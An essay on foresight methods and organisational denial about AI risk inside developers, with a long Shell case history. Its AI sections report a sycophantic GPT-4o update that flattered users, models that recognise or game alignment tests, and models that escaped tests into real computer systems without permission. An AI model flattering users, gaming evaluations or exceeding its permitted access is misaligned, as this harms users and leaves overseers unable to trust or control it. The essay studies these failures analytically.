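# Can Structured Foresight Exercises Overcome Organisational Denial About AI Risk Inside Developers?

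## What are foresight exercises, and what is organisational denial?

A foresight exercise is an organised session or process in which people work through possible futures to test their current plans and beliefs. Companies, governments and armed forces run such exercises, which range from a half-hour meeting with pens and paper to a year-long project for a planning department. The oil company Shell is the best-known corporate user. *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, defines foresight as the use of specific methods for studying the future, such as gathering early signs of change or describing what the future might be like. The usual argument for these methods is that forecasting falls short because, as the Government Office for Science points out, forecasters extend past trends and so assume that the world will stay broadly the same.

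Advocates also say the exercises can help in the harder case where managers already have evidence of a danger but prefer not to think about it, because an exercise requires them to spend an afternoon considering it. Whether this works matters a good deal for companies developing advanced AI, since some of the dangers have no precedent to forecast from.

### The main exercises

A hypothetical firm makes water pumps and buys all its control chips from one factory. The factory charges low prices and has never missed a delivery. Two people in the purchasing department know that it stands on a flood plain, but the flood risk is not in the board's five-year plan.

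In scenario planning, participants build several plausible, internally consistent futures and test a strategy against each. The pump firm's managers might write one future in which trade goes on as before, another in which a tariff doubles the price of chips, and a third in which a flood shuts the factory, then test the five-year plan against all three. The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-Testing* worksheet describes such a session, which lasts under two and a half hours. Ideally, four groups take one scenario each and sort the options into robust, redundant or in need of modification, and the session ends with a table of options against scenarios. The facilitator has to remind the groups not to alter a scenario to make a policy work better in it, because that is the easiest way to avoid an uncomfortable future. The same office has applied the method to AI, with five scenarios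 for 2030 that range from slower progress than expected to progress that takes off, as Global Government Forum reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

Scenario planning is meant to challenge the belief that there is only one possible future, much like the present. Advocates say that scenarios make managers less attached to their mental models, the pictures of how the world works that guide their decisions. There is less evidence for this than the method's popularity suggests. *Learning Through Scenario Planning* (Balarezo, 2015), a doctoral thesis written with full access to the biotechnology firm Novozymes, describes a literature full of practitioners' reports on their own interventions. It also notes research in which scenario-like presentations produced overconfidence, one of the biases that scenarios are supposed to correct.

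A premortem is quicker. The psychologist Gary Klein devised it more than thirty years ago, and the National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, a handout based on Klein's 2003 book, gives the steps. Once the team knows the plan, a facilitator pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has ended in total, embarrassing disaster, without saying why. Each person spends three minutes writing down reasons. At the pump firm, a purchasing clerk writes "the chip factory flooded". The facilitator then goes round the room taking one item from each person until the lists run out. The team deals with the two or three worst items and reviews the list every three or four months.

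Klein argues that when people worry about a plan, they usually still assume it will work, which limits what they worry about. Participants in an ordinary risk review are also often tacitly discouraged from finding a fatal flaw. The premortem therefore targets both confidence in the plan and the belief that colleagues who stay quiet must agree with it. McDermott (2023) recalls a 2022 masterclass where Klein demonstrated that silence can hide disagreement. Klein gave participants time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When Klein then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up, including McDermott's. She had noticed oddities but assumed that Klein must have a reason for them.

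A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which players take roles and respond to an unfolding crisis. In the pump firm's exercise, the facilitator announces on "Monday" that the factory is under water. By "Wednesday" a hospital and a mining company both want the last of the stock, a journalist is calling, and the players discover that none of them knows who may approve buying chips at triple the price. The exercise tests the players' belief that they would cope, which is easy to hold until they have to explain how, and it produces a list of gaps in procedure and authority.

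An assigned devil's advocate argues against the favoured plan, whatever their private opinion of it. The finance director, say, has to make the best case for ending the single-factory contract, and the others have to answer it. The assignment makes objecting less socially risky, since it is the director's job that day. It also gives colleagues an excuse to discount the objection, because they know the director may not mean it. The exercise is meant to counter the belief that there is no serious case against the plan.

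A stress test calculates how an organisation would fare under a specified severe shock. Say the pump firm holds four weeks' stock of chips and £12 million in cash, and spends £1.5 million a week on wages, rent and interest whether it sells pumps or not. If the factory stops for ten weeks, the firm trades normally for four, sells nothing for six and loses £9 million. It survives with £3 million, and the directors may feel reassured. A reverse stress test starts from the firm's failure and works back to what could cause it. The stock lasts four weeks and the cash another eight, so the firm fails in week twelve. The directors then ask what could close the factory for that long, and someone remembers that a neighbouring plant took five months to reopen after the last flood. An ordinary stress test challenges the belief that the reserves are big enough, but only for the shock that somebody chose.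 A reverse stress test addresses the belief that ruin is too remote to be worth describing.

### Denial, and what it is not

In all of these sessions, two employees already knew about the flood plain. If people simply hadn't asked them, the firm was badly informed, but if people had avoided asking, it was in denial. Organisational denial is a shared, motivated failure to acknowledge a danger, or what it implies, when evidence of it is available inside the organisation.

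The standard vocabulary comes from *States of Denial* (2001), by the sociologist Stanley Cohen. The book is mainly about how people and governments respond to atrocities, but it extends the idea of denial to institutions such as armies, police forces and bureaucracies. It distinguishes three kinds of denial. In literal denial, people reject the fact, for example by saying that the factory is not on a flood plain. In interpretive denial, they accept the fact but give it another meaning, for example by saying that the site has "seasonal drainage issues". Cohen's examples are official euphemisms, such as "transfer of populations" for forced expulsion. In implicatory denial, they accept the fact and its ordinary meaning, but not what it demands of their own conduct. They agree that a flood could ruin them, but still plan to renew the contract in March as usual. More evidence may overcome literal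 denial, but it is much less effective against implicatory denial, where, as Cohen puts it, knowledge itself is not at issue. The psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann described a closely related behaviour, defensive avoidance, in which people relieve the stress of a hard decision by delaying it, passing it to others or exaggerating the merits of the present course.

"Denial" is also a convenient insult, and anyone who rejects the charge can seem to prove it. Cohen notes that many denials are true statements made in good faith, and that the word strictly applies only when people in some sense know what they claim not to know. That rules out an organisation that never received the evidence. Secrecy is also different from denial, since leaders who hide a danger from outsiders may discuss it frankly among themselves and plan around it. One way to tell denial from deceit is to look at what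 people do with their own money. The economist Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) cites research by Cheng and colleagues on managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash. These managers were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries, and slower to sell as prices fell, which suggests that they weren't merely deceiving their customers.

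Reasoned disagreement is the hardest to tell apart from denial, because in both cases the organisation carries on as before. A workable test is to ask the people who dismiss a danger for their argument. Those who disagree can describe the danger in terms that people worried about it would accept, give reasons for thinking it unlikely or tolerable, and name the evidence that would change their minds, though they may still be wrong. If nobody has such an argument and the organisation treats the subject as closed anyway, it has a tacitly dismissed failure mode, which is a way things could go wrong that it treats as not worth examining without having argued that it is unlikely.

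One sign of denial that an outside observer can look for is evidence that the organisation has but does not act on. Bénabou quotes a 2008 inspector general's report on the US securities regulator, whose trading division became aware of numerous potential red flags before the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed "but did not take actions to limit these risk factors". Another sign is an open secret, or "undiscussable", that people avoid addressing. The Systems Thinker, a management publication, describes it as everyone's favourite story about the office, told as though the teller had no part in it.

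The most telling sign is a standard of proof that rises only for bad news. An experiment by Eil and Rao, which Bénabou reviews, gives this some support. Subjects received several rounds of accurate information about how their intelligence or attractiveness ranked against that of others. They adjusted their beliefs roughly as the laws of probability require when the news was good, but too little when it was bad, and a significant fraction paid money to avoid learning their exact score. The asymmetry disappeared when ranks were assigned at random, which suggests that the subjects could do the reasoning but that motive interfered. None of these signs is conclusive alone, since lawyers may have told staff not to discuss a topic, and an extraordinary claim deserves a high standard of proof. But a firm should be able to explain why it renews a contract on one favourable reference yet wants a hydrologist's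 report before it will discuss the river.

### How groups keep it going

Part of the mechanism is that employees keep quiet. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, used that term for employees' widespread withholding of information about potential problems. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, traces it to managers' fear of negative feedback and to their rarely stated beliefs that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is healthy. Employees conclude, sometimes on poor evidence, that speaking up is risky or pointless, and they pass this view on to one another. Top managers then mistake the silence for consensus. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) found that 34 of the 40 employees they interviewed had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important, most often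 because they feared getting a bad reputation and damaging relationships they valued. The interviewees were part-time business students at one New York university who volunteered for the study, so the 85% figure can't be generalised to all employees, though it seems safe to say that silence is common.

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris added that people protect the silence with skill and good intentions. *Unlocking Organizational Routines That Prevent Learning*, published by The Systems Thinker, defines defensive routines as habitual ways of interacting that shield people from threat or embarrassment and thereby prevent the organisation from learning. It describes a company whose managers refused pay rises on the grounds that the money was not in the budget. The chief executive protested that there was no budget for pay rises. In practice there was a covert one, which the chief executive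 may really not have known about, and managers tried to guess its size and used it as an excuse. Everyone was behaving sensibly by the company's own standards. Argyris (1995), in *Action science and organizational learning*, accordingly treats the routines as an unintended product of the theories that govern how individuals act.

Beyond the silence and routines that keep people from saying what they know, Bénabou's model explains why they might stop knowing it. In the model, colleagues work on a joint project and all receive the same news about its prospects. Each can accept bad news, or put it out of mind and keep enjoying the hope of success, at the risk of bad decisions later. Each person's payoff depends partly on their own work and partly on everyone else's. If the project destroys value in bad times, every colleague who presses on makes the loss bigger for all. The more colleagues ignore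 the news, the worse the truth becomes, and the stronger the temptation to ignore it too. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. If pressing on still does some good in bad times, the effect reverses, because other people's optimism makes the news less bad and so easier to face.

Let *q* be the probability of good news, *θ*<sub>H</sub> and *θ*<sub>L</sub> the project's value after good and bad news, and 1 − *α* the weight of other people's work in each person's payoff. A group can then settle into either shared realism or shared denial, for some range of the taste for hope, if

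(1 − *q*)(*θ*<sub>H</sub> − *θ*<sub>L</sub>) < (1 − *α*)(−*θ*<sub>L</sub>).

If *q* is 0.9 and the two values are 1 and −1, the left side is 0.2. If others' work carries half the weight, the right side is 0.5 and both states can persist, each because everyone else is already in it. If it carries a tenth, the right side is 0.1 and the trap disappears. So denial should spread most easily in closed groups whose members share a fate and have few ways out. Bénabou also shows that subordinates tend to follow their leaders into realism or denial, because leaders' mistakes harm subordinates more than subordinates' mistakes harm leaders.

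In Bénabou's model, sufficiently bad news ends denial in loosely tied groups. Where members' fates are closely tied or prior confidence is high, however, worse news can drive a previously realistic group into denial, so a grimmer scenario is not always more persuasive. Organisations in the model also have reason to protect dissent in advance, through devil's advocates or whistleblower rules, even though everyone may want to silence whoever brings bad news once it has arrived. A foresight exercise scheduled before anyone knows what it will reveal could serve the same purpose. These results are theoretical. Bénabou supports them with case studies and official inquiries, but acknowledges that there was no formal study of motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm at the time.

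### Voiced, believed, acted on

If denial can affect what people say, think or do, then an exercise can work in at least three ways. It can get a danger voiced, meaning that someone states it where decision-makers can hear. It can change beliefs, so that decision-makers think the danger more likely or more serious than before. It can change decisions, so that the organisation does something it would not otherwise have done, such as signing a second supplier.

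Teams can identify a risk without acting on it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, 68 people in all, who ran premortems early in a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Judged by the number of dangers voiced, the premortems did very well, but surprisingly few teams cut their designs back, even though excessive complexity was among their main worries. Gandhi (2021) measured confidence and behaviour separately in a series of online experiments, so that a drop in confidence could not be mistaken for a change in behaviour. Participants made a prediction or set themselves a goal, listed reasons for success or failure, and then both reported their confidence and had a chance to act, for instance by doing more research.

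A decision can also change when beliefs don't. The pump firm's bank might require the firm to have a second supplier before giving it another loan. Directors who still thought the flood was far-fetched would reluctantly agree, and the firm would be safer.

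## What risks do AI developers dismiss, when their leaders speak openly of catastrophe?

Unlike the pump firm's directors, who never mention the river, leaders of AI companies discuss the risk of catastrophe in interviews. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, has put the risk as high as 20%. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a September 2026 Axios article that gathers these estimates, describes an imaginary case in which Boeing's head of safety announces before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still doesn't know how to make it safe.

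So literal denial is rare at these companies, and an exercise to persuade their leaders that AI is dangerous would only repeat what they already say. Leaders may instead be in implicatory denial, accepting the danger but not the obligations that follow from it, or they may have narrower blind spots about their own company's conduct. Someone who readily discusses extinction may still assume that this month's tests work, that the monitoring is switched on and that the launch figures measure the right thing. The public evidence for these blind spots is much stronger than the evidence for implicatory denial.

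Some leaders do reject extreme risk outright. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." He argued that the wish to dominate comes from evolution rather than intelligence, that language models understand less of the world than a cat does, and that engineers will make AI safe through gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. Whether or not he is right, this is reasoned disagreement, because critics can answer each argument. An exercise at a company whose leaders think this way would have to start with whether the danger is real, while one at Anthropic or OpenAI could start with what the company does about it.

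### The case for implicatory denial

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's team for alignment science (the study of how to get AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), publicly agreed. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control.

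According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. That is a narrower charge than the headlines suggested. It comes close to describing implicatory denial, in which everyone accepts the risk and some people work on it full time, but the company keeps building.

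The word "denial" may not fit, though, for two reasons. First, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. People who do that recognise the risk but are discreet about it. Second, people inside Anthropic do discuss the subject. evhub's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which Hubinger posted under that username, began as a document for Anthropic's own staff. In it Hubinger judged most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones, and thanked 19 people for their comments and discussion, including two of Anthropic's co-founders.

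Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, follows an exchange about Anthropic's conduct between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Calvin listed actions that are hard to reconcile with a belief that AI could cause catastrophe, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped a unilateral commitment to slow or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary flexibility. He then listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money: backing California's SB 53, an AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular; putting strict biological-weapons filters on its models; delaying its Mythos model; and declining to sell to companies based in China.

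The two disagree about what the danger requires. Amodei's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a company that builds the technology responsibly raises standards across the industry, and has far more influence if its own models are among the best. This strategy includes both warning of catastrophe and building quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* describes a report in which Anthropic warned that its development path could eventually leave humans unable to control AI systems, and said that over 80% of the code it was adding to its own software came from Claude. Critics will see a company that admits the danger and carries on regardless, while supporters will see the openness that Amodei's strategy requires.

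An argument for doing what a company would have done for money anyway deserves some suspicion, though it can still be true. It helps to ask what would convince the company that its strategy had failed. One answer is a commitment to stop at a stated point, and by Calvin's account Anthropic's new policy made its answer vaguer. I think implicatory denial is no more than a reasonable suspicion here, because Anthropic's leaders have argued publicly for what they believe is the right response to the danger.

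### One case in full: the GPT-4o update

The narrower blind spots are better documented. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the company's first explanation "relatively thin" but likened the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. The second explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes with unusual frankness how the company overrode a hint from its own staff.

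The problem began in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

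In review, the update generally did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. It also did well in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company studies their ratings and habits. Experienced model designers also talk to each new model before launch, which staff call "vibe checks", and some reported that this one felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy.

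OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few experts felt uneasy. It released the update, and says it did so because users had reacted positively. Its account identifies the decision-makers only as "we", so an outsider can't tell whether the testers spoke to them or whether they only read about the testers' unease in a line of a summary. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

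The A/B tests were badly suited to catching sycophancy because they measured whether users liked the model, and people often like a flatterer. Much the same preference had helped train the model to flatter. If a sound update pleases users seven times in ten and a sycophantic one nine times in ten, good ratings are slight evidence for sycophancy, and they certainly don't refute a tester's unease.

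OpenAI tacitly dismissed the risk that users might like something that was bad for them. In its account, the company doesn't argue that this was unlikely. The standard of proof also looks lopsided, because testers' unease needed numbers to support it, while good numbers counted even though they couldn't detect the problem. But an honest mistake could look the same. Testers' hints are often vague, and developers don't write postmortems about models that felt slightly off but turned out to be fine.

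Testers only partly voiced the danger in this case, and their warning changed neither the decision-makers' belief nor their decision until after the model's release. OpenAI then promised to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to its testers. It acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus. These are changes in stated belief and in procedure. Evidence of a changed decision would be a later model that OpenAI held back because its testers were uneasy, despite good A/B test results.

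### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Users could see the flattery, but they cannot see a weakness in a company's checks for misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. The best public evidence on those checks comes from reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company makes its case for how much danger its models pose at a given date.

The reports themselves count against a simple charge of denial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the company's case into claims that critics can challenge separately, such as the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The report also lists ways the company could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than it believes. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes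 that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had earlier missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter, and that the gap affected its rating for chemical and biological misuse.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had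 the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

In the pump firm's terms, a hydrologist has agreed that the factory probably won't flood this year because the summer has been dry, but doubts the flood wall and isn't sure the river gauge works. The directors could truthfully tell the board that an expert had rated the risk low. But that rating would hold only while the weather stayed dry, and AI models keep getting more capable.

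METR's November work examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. A faster company has less time between the first sign of a danger and the arrival of a model that can do serious harm, so Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for such acceleration. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, and although it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, it added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

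METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

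The August wording looks more like selective disclosure than denial. The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, and people inside Anthropic had written down the more worrying sentence. But this was the second consecutive report in which the company's case was weak on the subject of its own speed. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which dealt with the February report, agreed that the risk was very low but said the report did not adequately support that conclusion, partly because its argument missed acceleration short of full automation.

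But outsiders got this wrong too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Since people with no shares in the company made a similar mistake, there is less need to explain the company's mistake by motive.

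Readers also have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the November evaluators found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, citing the evaluators' social ties to AI company staff and their lack of any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. If Gyges is right, METR is presumably biased towards leniency, which makes its criticisms more credible than its agreement that risk is low.

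One fairly clear candidate for interpretive denial, in which people accept a fact but give it a more comfortable meaning, is a letter to Congress that Anthropic later walked back. In the summer of 2026, as PBS reported, OpenAI and then Anthropic, roughly a week later, disclosed that models of theirs had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. The letter attributed Anthropic's incidents to a misconfigured test rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a less comfortable explanation: a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company's first search of its records had missed an incident, which staff traced only after assembling transcripts for METR, as Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of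 recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### How worried people can make up an unworried company

No one at an AI company has to be callous for this to happen. A company that cared only about money would consider bankruptcy and the end of the world equally bad, since its shares would be worthless either way. If racing ahead carried a 5% chance of destroying the world and going slowly carried a 20% chance of bankruptcy, the company would race. Almost every employee would prefer to go slowly, because people can survive a bankruptcy. Real companies have other motives and their staff have some influence, but the example raises the question of how a company could follow its financial interests against the wishes of nearly everyone who works there.

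Selective hiring is one way a company can arrive at a settled view without anyone changing their mind. If half of 1,000 good candidates worry about catastrophe, and one in five of the worried and four in five of the others would take the job, the company hires 100 worried people and 400 unworried ones. Some of the worried may then leave because they feel sidelined or can't stand the stress. If 30% of them leave each year, against 10% of the rest, about 13% of the remaining staff are worried after two years. This can happen without a policy, since interviewers who look for "culture fit" can produce the same result without noticing.

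A company that recruits people because they worry has a subtler version of the problem. Most people who join have accepted that it's better for a careful company to be at the frontier than to leave it to others, and those who reject that idea go elsewhere. Its staff could agree entirely about the danger and still include few people inclined to question the company's response.

The other mechanism is a collective action problem. Suppose a risky project needs thirty specialists. If one refuses to work on it, they lose their job and the company takes a month to replace them. If twenty refuse together, the project stops, but each would have to trust the other nineteen, and nobody wants to go first. Managers can make coordination harder, deliberately or not, by keeping the people who know most about the risk in a separate team, where their worries rarely reach the people building the product.

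These mechanisms are plausible, but there is little public data on how much they matter. Coxon's departure fits the pattern of attrition, but Hubinger has said much the same as Coxon while still leading a team. There are also more ordinary explanations. Many employees of any large company treat their work as a job and have no firm opinion about where it leads. Others sincerely think the world is safer if their employer stays in business instead of a more reckless rival. They may be right in a given case, but employees of competing companies can't all be right that their own company is the most careful.

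### Good faith, candour or marketing?

The most generous reading is that people inside these companies simply disagree about a hard question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether a model that does well on alignment tests has merely learned to game them. With evidence that poor, two honest people can look at the same results and one can put the danger at 1% while the other puts it at 30%.

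A second reading is based on how much the companies publish against their own interest, including much of the evidence above. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers more disclosures from the August report, including that Anthropic trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that unmonitored agents in one case had access to sensitive resources. A company in thorough denial would not have written these down. But disclosure shows only that somebody voiced a problem, and a company can disclose any number of problems while remaining in what Cohen calls implicatory denial.

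The third reading is that talk of catastrophe is marketing, because it implies that the product is very powerful. Hubinger's post appeared while Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public, and Axios reports that many people described it as either a communications gaffe or calculated "fear marketing". This reading doesn't fit Coxon well. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. The publicity may not have helped Anthropic either, since one response was Newport's essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Still, a departing researcher's sincerity is weak evidence about the executives who stayed, who could believe a warning and also notice that it is good marketing.

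If leaders' warnings of catastrophe are marketing, they should sound more frightened in public than among themselves. Internal documents would be the best test of this. Hubinger's staff memo and Coxon's remark about private fears are both evidence against it, but they are one document and one person's testimony. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would produce a far better sample.

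An observer could try to tell honest disagreement from denial by checking whether a company's mistakes mostly understate risk, since honest mistakes should fall in both directions. Most of the mistakes described here do understate it: the sycophancy that OpenAI's tests missed, the unnoticed filter gap, the overlooked incident and the understated speed-up. But reviewers look for understated dangers, and companies have little reason to announce that they once worried too much. A fair count would need a complete, dated record of a company's internal risk estimates to compare with what happened. Cotra complains that companies' current claims are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, which rules out that kind of scoring.

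Implicatory denial concerns what a company does, so evidence against it has to be a decision in which the company gave something up. There is some evidence of this kind. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, Cotra notes, but they did so after their models had got into other people's computers. A company that slowed down because of a warning from its own staff, before anything had gone wrong, would be much harder to accuse of denial.

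## Did scenarios change minds at Shell?

Management writers often say that Shell's planners imagined an oil crisis, its managers took the warning seriously, and when Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973, Shell was ready and its rivals were not. In a history of its scenario work, Shell (2013) likewise writes that its decision-makers "were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it".

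The main source is Pierre Wack, a French economist who directed the scenario work in Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981. His account in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985) is less flattering than the popular story. He describes a first set of scenarios that managers found useless, a second that most of them enjoyed but ignored, and a third that came only months before the oil embargo.

### Forecasts, and scenarios nobody could use

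In 1965 Shell introduced a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which covered the whole business from oil well to petrol station. It looked six years ahead, the first year in detail and the other five in outline. Wack writes that managers had unconsciously designed it for a world of "more of the same". That was reasonable enough at the time, because demand for oil had grown more steadily than demand for almost anything else.

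Because oil projects take so long to complete, Shell also commissioned some longer-term studies. One, on the year 2000, concluded that the company could not keep expanding as it had. The market would shift from favouring buyers to favouring sellers, prices would jump, and the big oil companies might fail to adapt. Shell then asked a dozen of its largest companies and divisions to look fifteen years ahead, and their results agreed. Shell's own people had therefore already reported the evidence before anyone in London tried to build scenarios from it.

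Wack was working for Shell's French subsidiary at the time and had become interested in the scenarios of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who had started advising corporations. The two obvious uncertainties in France were how much natural gas there would be and whether the government would keep favouring French oil companies over foreign ones. Two possible answers to each question gave four scenarios. Each scenario suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, and managers were no closer to a decision.

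The planners in London made much the same mistake in 1971. They took their first scenario almost unchanged from the old forecasts. In the second, the oil-producing countries tripled their tax on each barrel in 1975, when the Tehran agreement was due for renegotiation. The third assumed weak economic growth, and in the fourth coal and nuclear power took some of oil's market. The set was consistent and covered a wide range, but Wack sums up managers' usual reaction to such a set as "So what! What do I do with scenarios?"

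Wack disagreed with planners, who tend to conclude from this that managers can't cope with uncertainty. These managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on looking for oil that might not be there, but they had geological theory, surveys and comparable sites to guide them. The scenarios gave them four sets of numbers and no grounds for preferring any of them.

The planners therefore started looking for what Wack calls predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to arrive. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the water will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Someone in Benares who hears about the rain can therefore predict when the water will arrive.

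Shell's planners found that they could predict much about oil supply from the interests of the producing countries. They asked what they would do in each government's place. Iran would soon be pumping oil faster than it found more, so it would want higher prices instead of higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground than to save money that would lose value to inflation. No country had both ample reserves and ample use for the income. The United States, Europe and Japan all planned to import far more, so the producers would soon be able to restrict supply and would have good reason to do so.

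### The three miracles

In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers six new scenarios in two families. In the A family, a supply disruption came around 1975, and either private companies dealt with it, governments took over, or nobody solved it and an energy crisis followed. In the B family, there was somehow enough oil. Most of the managers believed in something like the B family, since the prevailing view at Shell was that the company would keep exploring, drilling, building refineries, ordering tankers and selling more.

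Wack's team took the future their managers preferred and worked out what would have to happen for it to come true. This was cleverer than piling up more evidence for an unpopular forecast, as planners usually do. One version, B1, required ten years of low growth, but a boom was already visible and no government would tolerate the unemployment. The planners couldn't justify another version, B2, which assumed that the world would muddle through, but they kept it because the worst does not always happen.

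The third version, B3, became known as the "three-miracles" scenario. The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding the reserves that the world would need by 1985, and business as usual required all of them to succeed. If the finds were independent, three provinces would all succeed less than 3% of the time, and five about once in 400. The second miracle was political, because countries with no use for more money would have to willingly deplete their only valuable resource to meet their customers' demand. The third was luck. Every well would be running at full capacity, leaving no spare output to cover a war in the region, a natural disaster or an unexpected peak in demand, so none of these could happen.

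Managers had been demanding strong evidence that a disruption would happen but none that it wouldn't. B3 made them examine the optimistic case as closely as the pessimistic one. It also used their colleagues' figures, which were harder to dismiss than a planner's opinion. An AI company could similarly ask what would have to go right for its current plans to be safe.

This method can be abused, because almost any future looks like a string of miracles if it is described in enough detail. A sceptic in 1972 could have said that the A family needed a miracle too, since rival governments would have to restrict supply together without undercutting one another. But business as usual needed every condition to hold at once, while disappointing exploration, a producer's self-interest or a war could each have led to a disruption. If three independent conditions each have a 70% chance of holding, the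 chance that all three hold is only about 34%. The method is fair as long as every condition listed is really necessary.

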